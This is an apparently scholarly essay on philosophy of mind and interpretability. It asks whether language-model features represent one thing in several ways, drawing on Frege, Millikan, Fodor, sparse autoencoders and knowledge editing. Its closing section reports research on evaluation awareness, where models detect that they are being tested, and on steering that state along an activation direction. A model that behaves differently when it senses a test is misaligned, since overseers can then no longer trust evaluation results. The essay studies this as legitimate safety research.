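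A researcher who accepts the economical view would report that the directions u and v are two vehicles with the same content, water, and that u feeds the computation about drinks while v feeds computations about chemistry. A Fregean would label u "water" and v "H2O", but the two reports predict the same behaviour.

Either report would be premature if v represented chemical vocabulary rather than water. To rule this out, we could check that v is inactive on technical passages about ammonia and on a passage about a swimming club called H2O.

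### Millikan on recognising the same thing again

Millikan (2021), in *Images of Identity*, argues that anyone who believes in mental representations should give up modes of presentation. She starts by asking how a mind represents that two of its thoughts are about the same thing. Repeating a representation is not enough, because you could see the same apple on two days, from the same angle and in the same light, and respond in the same way without recognising it as the same apple.

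For Millikan, recognising sameness means being disposed to combine thoughts in inference. Suppose you believe that A is smaller than B and that C is smaller than D. You can infer that A is smaller than D only if you take B and C to be the same.

Millikan uses an image from the philosopher Peter Strawson, in which a person's knowledge is a map. Each dot stands for an individual the person knows about, and the lines from it record the person's beliefs about that individual. When Anna learns that Kent is Superman, she removes one dot and moves its lines to the other. Millikan argues that keeping both dots and putting an equals sign between them would be equivalent, because from then on Anna's mind would treat the two as one symbol.

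If modes of presentation are dots, people usually have only one for each thing they know, and no two people ever share one. If they are instead ways of recognising a thing, there is no principled way to count them. In Millikan's example, you meet Kate at a party, lose sight of her behind a large man, hear her voice from the next room, recognise her in the street the next day and later hear news of her from friends. It isn't clear where one way of keeping track of Kate ends and another begins.

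Ways of recognising people can also fail. If you confuse Xavier with John and store everything you learn about either man at one dot, that dot stands for both. A Fregean mode of presentation is supposed to pick out one object, and a thinker is supposed to be able to tell whether two thoughts involve the same mode. Millikan argues that no way of recognising things can guarantee this.

Her argument works well against modes of presentation with those guarantees. It is less effective against a modest version, on which modes of presentation are only roughly shared and sometimes ambiguous. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, point out that many people know Cary Grant as a Hollywood star, while some also know of a poor boy from Bristol called Archie Leach. If you hear that Jim doesn't know that Cary Grant is Archie Leach, you learn a good deal about Jim's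 ideas, even if you have never met him. Papineau and Shea regard such ideas as associated with a concept, not as part of what makes it refer to Grant.

They also object that people can doubt identities they have long accepted. After years of believing that Grant was Leach, you might read something that makes you wonder whether Leach was really Clark Gable. If you had merged the two dots, you would no longer have the separate idea of Leach that this doubt requires. Millikan thinks people have to reconstruct that idea by guessing where each of their beliefs came from. Papineau and Shea find this implausible as an account of every case, and suggest ways to adapt her theory. The mind might keep a visual concept of a circle apart from the mathematical concept of points at an equal distance from a centre, because it stores them in different forms. It might also treat two symbols as the same for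 some purposes but not others.

Sight and touch fit both suggestions, since the perceptual system averages their two estimates of one height but keeps both. Having two vehicles for one thing is therefore not always a fault that learning should correct. In a network, researchers could find out which later computations combine two features and which keep them separate.

### Shea on content and causes

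Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, holds that a complete causal description of a system's internal workings need not mention content. Content explains how those workings connect with the system's surroundings and so enable it to perform its task. If u and v both correlate with water, and the model succeeds at its tasks because of those correlations, Shea's account implies that both represent water. The effects of each direction belong to the causal description. This supports the economical view, although Shea also thinks different kinds of system may need different theories of content.

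He also argues that a system's vehicles depend partly on its task. A device might take two groups of shapes on a screen, cut each shape in the first group into as many pieces as there are shapes in the second, and cut each shape in the second group into as many pieces as there are shapes in the first. It then merges the pieces in pairs. Given two shapes with a total area of 10 and three shapes with a total area of 14, it produces six shapes with a total area of 24, so it has multiplied the numbers of shapes and added the areas.

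If a school uses the device to teach multiplication, each whole shape is a vehicle and its exact area is irrelevant. A printer using the same device to estimate ink needs the total area and can ignore the boundaries between shapes. A researcher who reports two vehicles in a network has therefore already assumed something about what the network is doing.

### Vehicles cut too finely

Vehicles can differ in ways that make no difference to anything a researcher wants to explain. Suppose a layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix of weights, W. If we rotate the whole activation space by R and adjust the weights to compensate, the output stays the same:

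(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh

Every feature now has a new direction, but the network computes exactly what it did before. Retraining a network can also give it new directions, and two dictionaries trained on the same network can differ if only the random seed changes. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives another reason not to count directions. One public collection of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B contains 78 separately trained dictionaries for different parts of the model, and many of their features are probably duplicates. If we counted each feature as a separate vehicle, one model might have dozens of vehicles for salt.

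A natural reply is to sort vehicles by what the system does with them. In his later book, Shea treats two internal states as the same type of unit only if the system processes them the same way. By this standard, the rotation doesn't change how the vehicles are sorted, and two features with the same effects count as one. The directions u and v remain distinct because they feed different computations.

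Rupert worries that this standard is too strict, because a unit can probably keep its content while a system processes it differently in different contexts. A water feature might help with translation in one conversation and with a recipe in another, and we would not want to call it a different unit in each. Researchers therefore need to specify which differences in processing matter for the behaviour they are explaining.

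### Comparing two heads or two models

Explanations in psychology usually apply to more than one person. For example, people feel safer when they believe that Superman is present, but not when they believe that Clark Kent is. Aydede argues that if this difference lies in the symbols, different people must share the same types of symbol, and Fodor has no way to say when they do. Two people's symbols could be of the same type when they play the same causal role, but Fodor himself argues that people's beliefs differ too much for this. They could be of the same type when they are physically alike, but people's brains differ too. It is also unclear what it would mean for everyone to think in a common mental alphabet.

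Rupert replies with an example in which a villain approaches a crowd while Clark Kent stands near some television cameras. Some people beg Kent to fight, and others run. Following Susan Schneider, Rupert argues that those who run need not share any symbols. Each of them only needs two symbols for Kent that they do not treat as referring to the same person.

This explains why they all fail to ask for help, but not why they run. Rupert therefore also describes each person's active symbol by the contents of the representations it is connected with. In everyone who runs, it is connected with representations of being a reporter and being mild-mannered. The other symbol, connected with representations of a red cape and of flying, is inactive. These contents are referential, so different people can share them.

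Researchers could use the same method to compare models. Suppose two models each have two features for water. In each model, one leads to features for thirst and rain, while the other leads to features for hydrogen and molecules. Researchers could match the water features across models without finding any similarity between their directions.

This works only if the two symbols are connected with different contents. In Fodor's example, your symbols for Jackson and Pollock are each connected only with being a painter. Rupert could separate them by adding representations of the names themselves. He already uses such representations to explain how people who know Superman's secret keep it.

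### What a list of referents leaves out

Aydede also doubts that differences between symbols give the right kind of explanation. We explain why Oedipus married Jocasta by saying that he did not know she was his mother. This explanation does not seem to be about symbols in his brain. Fodor treats such cases as exceptions to the laws of psychology, which he states in terms of reference alone. According to one such law, people tend to do what they believe will bring about what they want. Oedipus wanted to avoid marrying his mother, yet he tried to marry Jocasta, who was his mother. Aydede replies that ordinary people easily explain and predict such cases, which would be surprising if the cases followed no general pattern.

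*When Fodor Met Frege* (2015) rejects most of Fodor's later defence of the claim that the language of thought solves Frege's problem.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz similarly objects that we distinguish thoughts about Mark Twain from thoughts about Samuel Clemens by the inferences they lead to, so the difference between them ought to be a difference in content. Rupert answers that the way we learn words makes this seem more obvious than it is. If a parent points to a zebra and says "look at the fep zebra", a child is unlikely to think that "fep" means "striped", because all zebras are striped. "Look at that fep animal" could well suggest that meaning. Children learn many words through such inferences and may come to assume that words that lead to different inferences refer to different things. A child who has learned different facts about uncles and brothers may even deny that Uncle Henry is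 Dad's brother.

This explains how we could come to believe that inference is part of content even if it were not, but it does not show that the belief is false.

A list of referents alone is inadequate for features, because someone who knows only that a model has two vehicles for water cannot predict which one will make it suggest a drink. Defenders of the economical view can answer this objection by including each vehicle's role in the report, as a fact about the vehicle. But if researchers must describe that role to explain the model's behaviour, it is fair to ask why the role should not count as content.

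### Role as content

In conceptual role semantics, a concept's content depends on how a thinker moves between that concept and others, so u and v have different contents because they lead to different features. The main difficulty, as Shea describes it, is that the contents of those other concepts depend on their connections too. If the content of "water" depends on its connection with "thirst", and the content of "thirst" depends on its connection with "salt", then the content of "water" depends on both, and eventually on the whole network. This view is called holism about meaning. Philosophers have tried to find a few privileged connections that fix each concept's content, but Shea thinks they have had little success, except perhaps with logical words such as "and".

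Grindrod argues that language models suggest a holist picture of meaning, but does not insist that this picture is true of human language. A model represents words as points in a space, with words of similar meaning close together. On this picture, a word's meaning depends on its place among other words, not on its connection with things in the world.

SAE features seem to offer an alternative, on which the meaning of "king" combines separate meanings such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod replies that a successful reconstruction does not reveal parts of a meaning. If you printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, you could reuse some columns to make other words, but the columns would not be parts of what the words mean.

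Actual features do not look much like basic meanings either. Grindrod examines which features an early dictionary uses for "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth". The four main features are one for forms of "grow", one for words ending in "-ing", one for verbs about the body, and one that seems to involve the first person and the passage of time. The feature for "grow" contributes the most, and it is hardly a simpler meaning from which "growing" could be built. In a random sample of features from another model, the labels include air conditioning systems, sports injuries and aviation regulations. Grindrod concludes that features are units of meaning on the same level as words and belong in the same network of similarities.

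These are good reasons to doubt that features are the building blocks of word meanings, but they don't show that the content of one feature depends on the others. Grindrod grants that the way researchers produce and label features suggests atomism, the view that each unit could have its meaning without the rest. Fodor was its best-known defender. Related features can have similar directions even if atomism is true. Salt and pepper occur in similar texts, so a network might give their features similar directions even if each feature got its content separately.

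### The instability objection

Fodor and Ernest Lepore object that holism makes meaning unstable. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, a small difference between two people's networks could leave no word with the same meaning for both. A holist can reply that similar meanings are enough for communication. Fodor and Lepore then ask what makes meanings similar. Distance in a space is one possible answer, but two words can be close together in one space and far apart in another, and a measure of distance within one space provides no way to compare that space with another.

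Grindrod answers by comparing nearest neighbours, a method developed in earlier work with colleagues. Two spaces capture a word's meaning in the same way to the extent that the word has the same neighbours in both. Suppose the five words nearest to "water" are "ice", "rain", "river", "steam" and "thirst" in one model, and "ice", "rain", "river", "steam" and "hydrogen" in another. The lists share four of their five words, and they can be compared even if the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Rotating a space leaves its angles and distances unchanged, so the comparison is also unaffected by the differences between vehicles that were not worth reporting.

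The answer works better for words than for features. We can tell that "rain" is a neighbour in both models because both use the same written word. Features have no shared spelling, so we would have to match them by their labels, the passages that activate them or their effects. If we use labels, we need to know that they are right before we can compare the features' meanings.

Grindrod also raises the problem that a network of neighbours needs separate items, but features are directions, and between any two directions there are infinitely many more. Grindrod replies that we should not expect to find a meaningful feature halfway between salt and air conditioning, so the meanings may be separate even though the space is continuous. This reply relies on our intuitions about meaning, but researchers could test it by steering a model along intermediate directions to see whether its behaviour changes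 gradually or in jumps.

Two features could also have similar directions and still affect different later layers, so a feature's nearest neighbours don't establish its role in computation. To find out whether u and v play different roles, we would have to intervene on them, not just measure their angles to other features.

Relations among representations also cannot determine when a feature is wrong. A water feature that responds to gin is mistaken because it refers to water, not because of its neighbours or its effects. A holist could add reference and say that content consists of what a representation stands for and the role it plays. Aydede observes that this pair is almost the same as Fodor's, except that Fodor calls it a concept and the holist calls it a content. For the two water features, a researcher following either theory would record that u and v stand for water, that u leads to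 drinks and that v leads to chemistry.

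## Do language models represent one thing in several ways?

The kitchen model's two water features are imaginary. Real models contain features that respond to one thing in many forms, but they also sometimes fail to apply what they learned in one wording when the wording changes.

### One feature for many appearances

The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, though it comes from an SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained only on text. The SAE's training could not have linked text and pictures, so the model itself must use much the same direction for both. The feature also responds to text that doesn't name the bridge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives the example "the coloured bridge in SF".

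Templeton and colleagues also found features that are active both on code with a security flaw and on abstract discussions of security flaws. A picture and a sentence can both represent the bridge, but flawed code usually has a flaw without representing one. A label such as "security flaws" therefore covers both examples of a property and texts about it.

Beckmann and Queloz regard the bridge feature as the counterpart of a human concept, because it connects the varied appearances of one thing. They call this ability "same-tracking", a term from Millikan, and explain it by how models learn. A model continuing a text about "San Francisco's most famous landmark" will do better if it can use what it learned from texts that name the bridge.

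Training also rewards a model for distinguishing between forms of the same thing when the difference helps predict the next word. A French passage about the bridge will probably continue in French, and a passage that uses "H2O" is more likely to continue with chemistry than one that uses "water". So we should expect a model to have features that preserve these differences as well as features that ignore them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports many features specific to particular languages, mostly in the middle and later layers, and finds that they influence which language a model writes in.

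A model can combine a feature for the bridge with a separate feature for French, just as it can combine "blue" and "square". Language-specific features would therefore be evidence that the model represents the bridge in several ways only if some of them were specific to both the bridge and a language.

### Whether the bridge feature is the only one

Amplifying the bridge feature affects answers on almost any subject. For a short time in 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with the feature amplified. Beckmann and Queloz quote a reply in which it named the Golden Gate Bridge as the most calorific food at McDonald's.

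Later layers clearly use the feature, but amplifying it can't show that all the model's information about the bridge depends on it. Researchers could test this better by switching the feature off and then asking about the bridge by name, by description, in several languages and with a picture. If the model still answered correctly in some of these cases, it would have another way to access the same information.

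*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, points out that text at the feature's median activation is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own grading. It estimates from the published graph that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations. One reader replied that strong activations matter more to the model's predictions, although weak ones matter too.

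A feature should be strongly active on both a picture and a sentence, because it might be weakly active on many unrelated inputs as well. It should also be reliably active. The critique suggests checking this by searching a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and seeing how often the feature responds. Researchers could do the same with descriptions and photographs. If the feature missed most descriptions, it would respond to the bridge in fewer forms than the published examples suggest.

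### Edits that do not carry over

Some of the evidence for separate representations comes from attempts to edit the facts stored in a model. Chalmers notes that such edits often work in only one direction. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may answer "Rome" when asked where the tower is, but leave the tower out when asked about the sights of Rome.

This failure could happen even if the model had exactly one representation of the Eiffel Tower and one of Rome, because it comes from how the model stores facts. Common editing methods change what the model retrieves when it processes the name of a particular subject, here the tower. A question about Rome starts from a different subject, and the model may have stored the connection between the tower and its city separately for each.

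The separate handling of "cheese" and "fromage" is closer to Frege's astronomer, because a new fact about cheese edited into a model in English may not carry over to French. But an edit that takes effect before the model has connected the two words will affect only one of them, even if a later layer has a single feature for cheese. Researchers could check this by finding the shared feature and changing what the model does with it. If the new fact then appeared in both languages, the separation would exist only in the earlier layers.

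### The same question in other words

Unedited models can also give different answers when only the wording changes. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, tested this on GPT-3.5, a now outdated OpenAI model from 2023. They asked the model a question, had it paraphrase the question or translate it into German, Italian, Dutch or Swedish, and then asked it the new version. Because the model wrote the new versions, it should have treated them as equivalent to the originals. Native speakers judged most of the wording correct.

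The questions asked about simple facts, such as who won a medal in Olympic downhill skiing. On the skiing questions, the model gave the same answer to the original and the English paraphrase 61.5% of the time. When Ohmer and colleagues repeated the original wording, its answers agreed 88.9% of the time, so chance variation explains only part of the inconsistency.

Agreement on a wrong answer is better evidence of a shared representation than agreement on a right one. A model could learn the capital of Morocco separately from English and German texts and get it right in both languages, but it is less likely to learn the same mistake from both. GPT-3.5 was less consistent when its original answer was wrong, which suggests that some of its agreement came from learning the same fact more than once.

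The model also tended to do better when the language of the question matched the subject. For example, its accuracy on the birth years of Dutch writers was almost 4 percentage points higher in Dutch than its average across the five languages. Unlike in the case of "cheese" and "fromage", the writer's name stayed the same and only the question around it changed. The model may therefore represent the writer in the same way each time but retrieve the birth year more easily in Dutch.

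The paraphrases have a similar limitation as a test of Frege's idea. As Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge, two wordings can have the same sense as well as the same reference. If a model answers two such wordings differently, it is making a finer distinction than a Fregean would, probably because of the words themselves.

### Sentences about what people want

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) asked whether models represent the fact that swapping two names for one thing can change the truth of a sentence, as in the Superman case. Philosophers call this referential opacity. For example, someone may want to meet their neighbour Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, because they don't know that he has been there. The swap makes no difference in a sentence about speaking Lao, since anyone who speaks Lao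 speaks the official language of Laos.

Wu and colleagues generated thousands of such sentence pairs, using only names and descriptions that the model could already connect. They then trained a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the sentences in each pair were equivalent. The probe was 100% accurate for both GPT-2-XL and BERT-large.

The probe could have achieved this using the verb alone, since the sentences were always equivalent with "speak" and never with "want." Wu and colleagues therefore joined the two kinds of sentence, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin," so that both verbs were always present and the answer depended on which half contained the swap. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, where guessing gives 50%.

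They suspected that the difficulty arises because an expression's contribution depends on its context. To test this, they trained small models from scratch on an artificial language of logical formulas. When each formula's meaning was independent of its context, a probe on a model similar to GPT-2 could tell with 98.8% accuracy whether two formulas were equivalent. When they changed the language so that some symbols could reverse the meaning of others, accuracy fell to 79.9%.

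GPT-2 and BERT date from 2019 and 2018, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The test also measures a different ability from the one at issue here, because passing it requires a model to represent the fact that *other people* can think of one man in two ways. A model could do this with a single representation of Gagarin, just as we can understand the neighbour's ignorance without sharing it, and it could fail the test even with two separate ones.

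### Finding a person and describing the route

A description such as "Amber's parent's friend" has both a referent and a structure. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno, 2026) compares how well models and people handle each, using the Personal Relation Task. Each prompt listed the friends, enemies, parents and children among six people. In one version, participants had to name the person described, for example Felicia. In another, they had to write the description's structure as a formula, friend(parent(amber)).

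In an abstract version, arbitrary letters stood for the people and relations, so the answers became "q" and "x(k(h))". Five models from 2024 and early 2025 each answered 1,280 questions, with two to five relations in each description. The human results come from 32 people, who each answered eight questions, all with two relations.

On average, the models were right 95.0% of the time when giving the formula and 79.8% when finding the person. People showed the opposite pattern, with 71.1% for the formula and 82.8% for the person. The contrast remained when Evelo and colleagues compared only descriptions with two relations. Working back from the published averages gives approximate scores for each version:

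| | Person, in English | Formula, in English | Person, in letters | Formula, in letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 94% | 97% | 66% | 93% |
| People | 84% | 89% | 81% | 53% |

In English, both people and models did slightly better with the formula, which is easy to write because it only requires rearranging the words of the question and adding brackets. They show opposite strengths only with letters, when people struggle to write formulas and models struggle to find the person.

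Evelo and colleagues suggest that models are worse at finding referents because they learn from text rather than from dealing with things in the world. But the six people existed only in the prompt, for humans and models alike, so models may instead have trouble keeping track of a long chain of arbitrary letters. A version of one model with extra training in reasoning had a smaller gap between the two tasks, which fits the second explanation.

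The task is relevant to modes of presentation because "Amber's friend" and "Bryan's enemy" can pick out the same person. A model that does well on both tasks can distinguish the two descriptions and work out that they both lead to Christina. But it may do much of this in its written answer. Each prompt included a worked example, and the models had to answer in the same format, so they could write down each person along the way.

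To see what happens inside a model, researchers could have it answer without writing out the steps, then check whether both descriptions of the person lead to the same internal state and whether that state still contains information about which description was used. If the state identified both the person and the description, the model would have something like a referent together with a way of reaching it.

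### Referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, proposes that we refer to things through "referential profiles" rather than through a simple link between a word and a thing. A profile is an organised set of descriptions, memories, inferences, feelings and habits of correction that directs an expression at something. One person's profile for Paris might include a childhood trip, and another's only maps and news reports. They can still talk about the same city because they can correct each other's mistakes and tell it apart from other places. A language model has no childhood experiences, but Rhee argues that training gives it a numerical version of what people's profiles leave in text.

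Rhee takes the Golden Gate Bridge feature as evidence of such a profile. The model receives the name as several tokens and joins them into a representation of one landmark. Rhee adds that once the model has written "Golden", the active profile makes "Gate" and then "Bridge" very likely. But a model that had only memorised the phrase would continue in the same way, and this model's separate feature for words in "Golden Gate" phrases might be enough to complete the name. The bridge feature also activates on pictures and on descriptions that don't name the bridge, which is better evidence for Rhee's proposal.

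Rhee also cites "knowledge neurons", which Damai Dai and colleagues found in BERT in 2022 and which help the model complete factual statements. Rhee argues that several wordings can lead the model to the same fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, so the neurons must contribute to something more stable than one string of words. GPT-3.5's inconsistency suggests that this stability has limits, at least in older models.

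How many profiles a model has for one thing is less clear. Rhee describes a profile as everything that directs "Paris" at the city, which suggests one profile per thing. But Rhee also lists a capital-city profile, a cultural profile and a profile connected with the 2015 attacks, and says that context selects among them. These could be several representations of Paris or several parts of one. Rhee's list also includes a profile for Paris, Texas, a different city, so switching to it changes which city "Paris" refers to and not just how the model presents the same city.

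We could make the proposal more definite by testing whether a model uses information from one context in another. Suppose a model reads in a story about a political protest that Paris has a new mayor. If it uses this when asked who runs the city that contains the Louvre, the political and cultural "profiles" are better described as parts of one profile. If it doesn't, there is some reason to count them separately.

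Beckmann and Queloz's view is easier to apply, because it involves looking for a single feature that is active across a thing's appearances. It is less useful when no such feature exists. If a model never connects "cheese" with "fromage", we could say that it has two concepts of cheese, or that it has only part of one. We can't use their account of what unites a concept to choose between these descriptions.

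### Words or things

Mach's square can look different while the figure itself stays the same, so the change must be in the viewer. Text rarely offers such a clear case, because two ways of presenting a thing are usually given to a language model as two different strings of words. Any feature that distinguishes them may represent only the words.

This makes evidence for separate representations harder to interpret than evidence for shared ones. The bridge feature can't represent only the English name, because it is also active on pictures and Chinese text. If a feature is active on just one of two names, we can't rule out in the same way that it represents only that name.

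*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* argues that a model trained only on text seems to treat words as always having indirect reference, as Frege thought they do in reports of what someone believes. The model's internal space would then resemble a system of senses, with no direct connection to the things themselves. Even if this is right, senses are distinct from words, so we can still ask whether a feature stays the same across different wordings and whether it varies between uses of the same words.

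Saul Kripke describes a case in which someone thinks of one man in two ways but uses the same name each time. Peter hears of a pianist named Paderewski and later of a politician named Paderewski. He assumes that they are two people, but they are the same man.

Researchers could give a model a similar history. They would train it further on invented documents about a man called Varenko. Some would report his concerts and others his speeches in parliament, and none would mention both careers. The researchers would then look for features that become active on his name in passages about concerts. Three further kinds of passage would help to show what each feature represents:

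| What the feature might represent | Varenko at a concert, called only "he" | Another pianist at a concert | Varenko in parliament, by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "Varenko" | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| Being a pianist | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Varenko, however presented | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Varenko as a pianist | Active | Inactive | Inactive |

A feature that fitted the last row would separate two ways of presenting Varenko without depending on his name. To check that the model uses it this way, the researchers could put a fact only in the concert documents, such as Varenko's fear of flying, and then add the feature's activity to a passage about the politician's travel plans. If the model started to suggest the train, but didn't when they added a feature for pianists in general, the first feature would give it access to what it had learned about Varenko as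 a pianist.

However, the same documents could have described two men with the same name. The model's activations would then be the same, so they can't show whether the model has two representations of one man or one representation of each of two men. The researchers would therefore have to tell the model that the pianist is the politician and test it again.

If the model then applied the fear of flying to the politician but kept its separate feature for the pianist, it would have two representations of Varenko and treat them as representations of one man. If a shared feature replaced the separate one, the model would have merged the two representations, as Millikan thinks people do. If the model repeated that the two are the same man but still booked the politician a flight, it would have learned the sentence without connecting its information about him.

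## Does the purpose of an explanation decide the grain?

A model might say that the pianist Varenko and the politician Varenko are the same man, but treat them as different people when it books flights. The description "It believes they are the same man" would help someone predict its answers to quiz questions, but mislead someone who lets it arrange travel. How precisely to state the content may therefore depend on what the statement is for. Philosophers and interpretability researchers disagree about how much the purpose matters.

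### One correct content

A realist about content holds that each feature has one correct content, whether or not anyone can find it. This view is attractive mainly because it makes sense of error. When the kitchen model's water feature responds to gin, the model has either made a mistake or not, and it would be odd if that depended on who was studying it.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend something close to realism, though for explanations of whole networks and not for the content of single features. They argue that a trained network contains an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They reason that training data reflect regularities in the world, and that a network that copes with new cases must have captured some of them. A researcher's explanation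 therefore has something to match. They call an explanation faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer are close to the network's actual activations, so an explanation can predict every output and still be unfaithful if it gets the steps wrong.

This is a good case for realism about mechanisms, but it does not extend to content. Suppose two explanations of the kitchen model agree on every number, but a direction is labelled "water" in one and "clear drinkable liquid" in the other. They are equally faithful, so the realist needs a theory of content to choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Harding's three criteria for representation, and Harding allows that there may be no fact about which of two properties a state represents if no intervention can separate them. A realist can insist that there is a fact even then, but no experiment on the network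 could reveal it.

### Several explanations of one network

Williams and colleagues reject the assumption that a network has a "One True Decomposition", a single natural division into parts that holds whatever we want to explain. Biologists do without this assumption. They can treat a neuron's firing as one simple step when explaining how an animal sees, or they can explain the firing itself in terms of ion channels. Neither explanation is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, dictionaries of different sizes can serve different aims, so feature splitting is not an anomaly.

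In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) agree that the right level of analysis depends on the phenomenon, but they treat the choice of level as a hypothesis that evidence from neighbouring levels can overturn. This could help prevent people from defending any label at all by finding a purpose it suits. In the prefrontal cortex, for instance, researchers can still decode what task an animal is doing after they exclude the neurons that respond selectively to it. An explanation that mentioned only those neurons would therefore miss something, whatever its purpose.

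A more serious difficulty is that different levels of mechanism are compatible, but different contents for the same vehicle may not be. A neuron's firing doesn't conflict with the opening of its ion channels, and "liquid" and "water" can both be correct for different directions. But if a single direction had both contents, its response to gin would be a mistake under "water" and not a mistake under "liquid", and it can't be both. The argument against a One True Decomposition is about how to divide a network into vehicles, so it doesn't settle whether a given vehicle has one content or several.

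### Content as a gloss

The philosopher Frances Egan argues in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* that vehicles are real, but their contents depend partly on what a theorist wants to explain. Her simplest example is an adding machine. One mapping groups the machine's physical states into symbols, and a second assigns numbers to the symbols. The machine adds if the states that stand for 2 and 3 cause the state that stands for 5. The first mapping describes the machine's causal structure, and Egan compares it to the way biologists group chemical structures into genes. The second mapping is an interpretation, and the machine would run the same way without it.

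According to Egan, the same is true of explanations in cognitive science. The "theory proper" specifies the mathematical function that a system computes, the steps it takes to compute it, and the things in its normal surroundings that its internal states vary with. This is enough to explain when the system succeeds and when it fails. Statements such as "this state represents a fly" are a gloss on the theory. They connect the theory with the ability we set out to understand and help us follow the flow of information. A gloss can also guide research before the theory exists, as when a vision scientist calls an unknown structure an "edge" and then looks for the process that detects edges.

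The dispute about the frog is then easy to resolve. A theorist explaining the frog's role in its pond will say that its state represents a fly, while one explaining how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Detecting undetached fly parts would feed the frog just as well as detecting flies, and Egan thinks we choose "fly" only because our language has a word for it.

The theorist can't choose just any content. We couldn't say that the frog's states represent share prices, because they don't track them. Egan's account also allows for error, since activity without a fly is a mistake once we have settled on "fly". But whether a pellet has fooled the frog then depends on the purpose of the research. That may be acceptable for frogs, but it is harder to accept when we ask whether a model lied. Lying involves saying something one believes to be false, and an investigator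 should not be able to change the answer by changing the aim of the investigation.

Egan could reply that the theory proper already includes everything the model did and would have done, and that only the description "lied" varies with our aims. The reply is reasonable if we want to predict the model, but less so if we want to hold somebody responsible. There is also a risk of regress, because theorists' aims are themselves mental states with contents. If every content depended on somebody's aims, we would need another theorist to interpret the first. Egan avoids this by limiting the account to explanations of cognitive abilities, rather than offering it as a general theory of representation.

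### Content fixed from the inside

Chalmers distinguishes wide content, which depends on a system's surroundings, from narrow content, which depends only on its internal states. Two copies of one network, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, will produce the same output when given the same text, although one has learned from texts about H2O and the other from texts about XYZ. An explanation of their output can therefore leave out the chemistry. Chalmers holds that all mental states have both kinds of content, and that narrow content may be enough for many purposes in interpretability.

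His example of a relatively narrow description, "the clear liquid around here", is coarser than "H2O" because it leaves out chemical composition, but finer because it specifies a way of presenting the liquid. "The liquid that falls as rain" would pick out the same liquid on each planet as his description does, yet it might suit a different feature. Someone who uses narrow content to avoid questions about chemistry therefore has to choose a mode of presentation instead.

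The description must also fit the model. A model trained only on text has never seen anything clear, and "around here" has no obvious meaning for a program that runs in several data centres at once. Each word in the description raises the same problem as "water" did. Chalmers claims only that such descriptions usually lose little explanatory power, which is itself a judgement about what the explanation is for. He calls himself an explanatory pluralist and accepts that a system's algorithms will often be a better basis for predicting it than its beliefs and goals.

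### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Chalmers nevertheless thinks that interpretability needs to identify the model's beliefs and goals. A feature dictionary can at best list the concepts active at a given moment. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". To tell these apart, researchers have to identify whole propositions. They also have to identify the model's attitude to each proposition, because believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one.

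Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which one system would record another's attitudes over time. In his small example, the log of a chess program shows the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, he allows for attitudes in a thin sense, in which even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim for 70.

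Researchers have made some progress with propositions. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play Othello, then trained probes to read from its activations whether a given square held a black or a white tile. When they changed the activations so that the probe's output switched from black to white, the network's moves suited the altered board. Feng and colleagues developed probes that detect which name a model has linked with which country. These can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy, not just that Greg and Italy were both mentioned. Both methods are designed to find something like belief, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend them to goals.

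We have to state content more precisely to attribute a belief or goal than to list active concepts. One reason is that a belief is true or false and a goal is met or unmet, so to attribute either we have to say under what conditions. We can list "water" as an active concept without stating any such conditions.

Beliefs and goals also explain actions only in combination. Chalmers relies on much the same principle as Fodor, that a system does what it believes will achieve its goals. Suppose a household robot has the goal of saving water and believes that a tank of H2O is leaking. If we state both contents by their referents, we will predict that it repairs the tank. But the prediction will be wrong if the robot has never connected its two ways of representing water. A list of active concepts can't go wrong in this way, because it doesn't predict what the robot will do.

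### A state that researchers read as "I am being tested"

Developers test how their models behave by putting them in invented situations, and the models increasingly detect the tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and have looked for the internal state behind it. That state's proposed content is a whole proposition, that the model is being tested, and the supposed attitude toward it is belief.

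*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual approach, applied to six open-weight models. The researchers collected activations on ordinary conversations with real users and on questions from tests of honesty and truthfulness, and used the contrast to find a direction for evaluation awareness. In the simplest version of this method, the direction is a difference between two averages:

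v = (average activation on tests) − (average activation on conversations)

Researchers steer the model by replacing its activations h with h + αv, where a positive α should make it more aware and a negative α less aware.

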